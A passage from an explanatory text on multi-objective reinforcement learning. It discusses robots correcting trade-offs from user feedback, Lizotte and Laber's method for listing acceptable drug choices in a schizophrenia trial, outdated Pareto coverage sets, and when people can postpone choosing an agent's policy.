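The apologies led to significant improvements for every user who minded only one of the two harms. In one room, from most starting settings, the robot stopped running over the cat's tail and still nearly always finished the job, though it now displaced the table. Sparing the table in the other room interfered more with the cleaning. From the four settings that prioritized cleaning, the share of trials in which the robot spared the table rose by 70 to 90 percentage points, but the share in which it finished the job fell by 70. Training had never found the longer route that does both, so the robot had no better policy to switch to.

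For users who minded both harms, the robot could not fully succeed. In one room it disturbed the cat and apologised in all 800 runs. Its method for choosing actions considers the table before the cat when both have priority, so the designers, rather than the user, had decided which harm came first. In the other room the robot sometimes gave up on cleaning, which Harland and colleagues consider desirable when the harm would be serious.

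Their later *Adaptive Alignment* proposal, which has not yet been tested in experiments, would let the agent interpret facial expressions and tone of voice. A learned model of the user would turn each reaction into a change of weights. In one version, the change for each objective depends on the strength of the reaction and how far the result fell short of an ideal. Suppose the ideal is (10, 10) and the robot runs C. The shortfalls are 3 for deliveries and 4 for quiet, so without other information a frown would shift the weights towards quiet. If a patient frowned because her medicine was late, the robot would become quieter and might deliver the medicine even later. However, Harland and colleagues want the model to take context into account, and they suggest that unexplained reactions could reveal objectives nobody listed.

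They also propose moving the agent to a neighbouring policy on the front instead of jumping to a distant one. Users may find this steadier, but large corrections take longer. They acknowledge that any such method can correct the agent only after something goes wrong, and that the correction then fits the previous situation. If the night shift wants quiet and the day shift wants deliveries, a robot that always adopts the last shift's correction will be wrong on every shift. Storing a profile for each shift would solve that case, but profiles don't help when the first mistake causes harm that can't be repaired.

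### Offering several acceptable actions at each step

In *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, Lizotte and Laber (2016) leave the choice to a doctor and patient at every step. Their software lists the actions that remain reasonable and shows the expected results of each. Choosing at each step suits long illnesses because a patient's experience of one drug may change how much they mind side effects when they choose the next.

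The software works backwards from the last step, where it keeps every action that no other action dominates. At earlier steps, an action's results depend on what people will choose later, so the software calculates one value vector for each policy they might follow afterwards. A lenient rule keeps an action if at least one of its vectors is not dominated by any vector available from another action, while a strict rule requires this of all its vectors.

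In the left and right turn example, the lenient rule allows both turns and then both outcomes, so the staff can still end up with (0, 4). The strict rule rejects both turns because each can lead to a dominated result, which leaves no options. Lizotte and Laber note that this can happen. If the robot could also take a lift that led to (6, 6) or (5, 7), the strict rule would allow only the lift. That protects staff who may change their minds, but a ward that firmly wants ten deliveries loses its best plan.

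They applied the method to 1,460 patients from an 18-month trial of drugs for schizophrenia. Patients started on one of five drugs and could later switch, with different options depending on whether the first drug had failed to work or had caused side effects. The two objectives were fewer symptoms and a lower body mass index, since many of these drugs cause weight gain. The table gives the average number of first drugs each rule would offer.

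| Rule | Drugs offered, out of five |
|---|---|
| Best under some weighted sum, with weights fixed throughout | 2.26 |
| Lenient rule | 4.14 |
| Lenient rule, ignoring small differences | 4.30 |
| Strict rule, ignoring small differences | 2.56 |

Small differences here are those of up to 2.5 percentile points, which a doctor might reasonably disregard. But disregarding them can let a drug that is itself eliminated remove another from the list. Suppose differences of up to 0.5 don't matter and drugs A, B and C score (4.9, 4.9), (3, 5.2) and (1.8, 5.6). A eliminates B, which is much worse on one objective and barely better on the other. B eliminates C for the same reason. But A doesn't eliminate C, which is better by 0.7 on the second objective. If A and C are the only drugs on the list, the doctor can choose either, but adding B leaves only A. Lizotte and Laber avoid this by eliminating a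 drug only if another is at least as good on everything and clearly better on something. They use the looser comparison only to attach warnings, and the third row of the table leaves out the drugs with warnings.

Lizotte and Laber prefer rules that offer more choice, if they are otherwise acceptable. But a doctor who is offered four of five drugs learns little from the list itself and has to rely on the expected results beside each name. They also write that a patient who follows the lenient rule can still reach a Pareto-optimal result after their preferences change. The left-turn example shows that this isn't guaranteed for every change. The strict rule does guarantee it, and in this trial it still left slightly more choice than fixed weighted sums.

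The computation required limits the method to short sequences of decisions. For patients who changed drugs because of side effects, there were more than 10¹²⁴ ways to assign permitted second drugs to the patients in the data. Lizotte and Laber considered only those that a simple statistical rule could produce, which reduced the number to 1,213. The computation can still grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the method is practical for two or three changes of treatment but not for controlling a car.

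### Sets that go out of date

A hospital that chooses on time may still choose from an outdated coverage set, for example because the agent's likely starting states have changed. Roijers and colleagues warn that with several objectives, which policies belong in the set can depend on how likely each starting state is.

Suppose the robot starts half its nights at an east dock, where it can get (10, 0) or (4, 4), and half at a west dock, where it can get (0, 10) or (4, 4). The policy that takes (4, 4) at both docks is dominated, because taking (10, 0) at the east dock and (0, 10) at the west averages (5, 5). Then the west dock develops a fault, and the robot starts nine nights in ten at the east one. The policy that averaged (5, 5) now averages (9, 1), and the two policies that take (4, 4) at only one dock average (9.4, 0.4) and (3.6, 4.6). None of these dominates (4, 4). The policy that takes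 (4, 4) at both docks therefore belongs on the Pareto front, but the algorithm deleted it when both docks worked.

The environment can change as well. Abdelfattah, Kasmarik and Hu (2023) point out in *A Robust Policy Bootstrapping Algorithm for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* that methods for computing coverage sets usually assume that actions keep having the same effects, so the set has to be optimised again after a change. One of their examples is a rescue vehicle that must find victims quickly while avoiding fire and floods, which may spread as it works.

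To address this, they divide the possible weights into a limited number of regions and learn one stepping-stone policy for each. They select these policies for stable performance across the region rather than the highest score at one weighting. When the user's weights or the environment changes, the agent starts with the stepping-stone policy for that region and specialises it. They report that this did significantly better than two existing methods in changing environments and about as well in stable ones. The agent still performs below its best while it adapts, which matters more in urgent work, such as in a burning building, than in mining.

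A change in the list of objectives is harder to handle. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes an earlier method for making agents follow social and legal norms, in which the agent had to be retrained whenever a norm was updated. The newer method treats each norm as a separate objective, partly to overcome such limitations. This makes it easier to change the priority of a norm the agent already knows, but it can't help with a norm that nobody had thought of during training, because the agent has never tried to satisfy it.

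The hospital can prepare for this by keeping recordings of the policies that its algorithm deletes. If it later decides that distance from patients matters, it can score the recordings on distance and may find that E is worth reconsidering. The search will be incomplete because the algorithm didn't optimize for distance, but it takes much less computation than training from scratch.

Staff can detect many other changes by comparing predictions with results. If C was predicted to make seven deliveries a night but has averaged five for two weeks, the other value vectors are probably wrong too, and the set needs recomputing.

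### When postponement is workable

Whether people can leave a trade-off open until the agent is running depends on how long they have to choose, whether the agent can undo what it does before they choose, how many choices they have to make, and whether the objectives are known. The cases below differ in all four respects.

| Case | Time to answer | Undoing earlier steps | Answers needed | Objectives |
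|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital robot waiting at its dock | Minutes | Nothing to undo yet | One a night | Mostly known |
| Drugs for a long illness | Days | Partly possible | A few | Known, but patients may add some |
| Software agent working on a copy of the files | As long as needed | Possible | Many, unless it groups them | Often incomplete |
| Self-driving car in traffic | Under a second | Usually impossible | Many an hour | Mostly known |

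People have to choose among the remaining policies before the first step at which those policies differ. The robot at its dock can wait for an answer, as long as someone gives it before the robot turns left or right. The car can't get an answer in time, so people have to choose its policy before it drives, and they can use a coverage set to do so.

If earlier steps can't be undone, the agent should wait or take a step that keeps the main options open, like the robot in the lobby. If it can do neither, someone has to settle the trade-off in advance. Designers can estimate how much time people will need to answer the agent's questions by multiplying the expected number of questions by the time a careful answer takes. If that is more time than people have, the agent should group its questions or ask for a general rule that covers them all.

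If the list of objectives is incomplete, the set may lack the policy people would want, however long they have to choose. A short trial is then more useful than longer deliberation. The software agent can work on the copy of the files for a day while its user looks for problems that the listed objectives don't cover. The user should choose a policy for the real files only after this trial.
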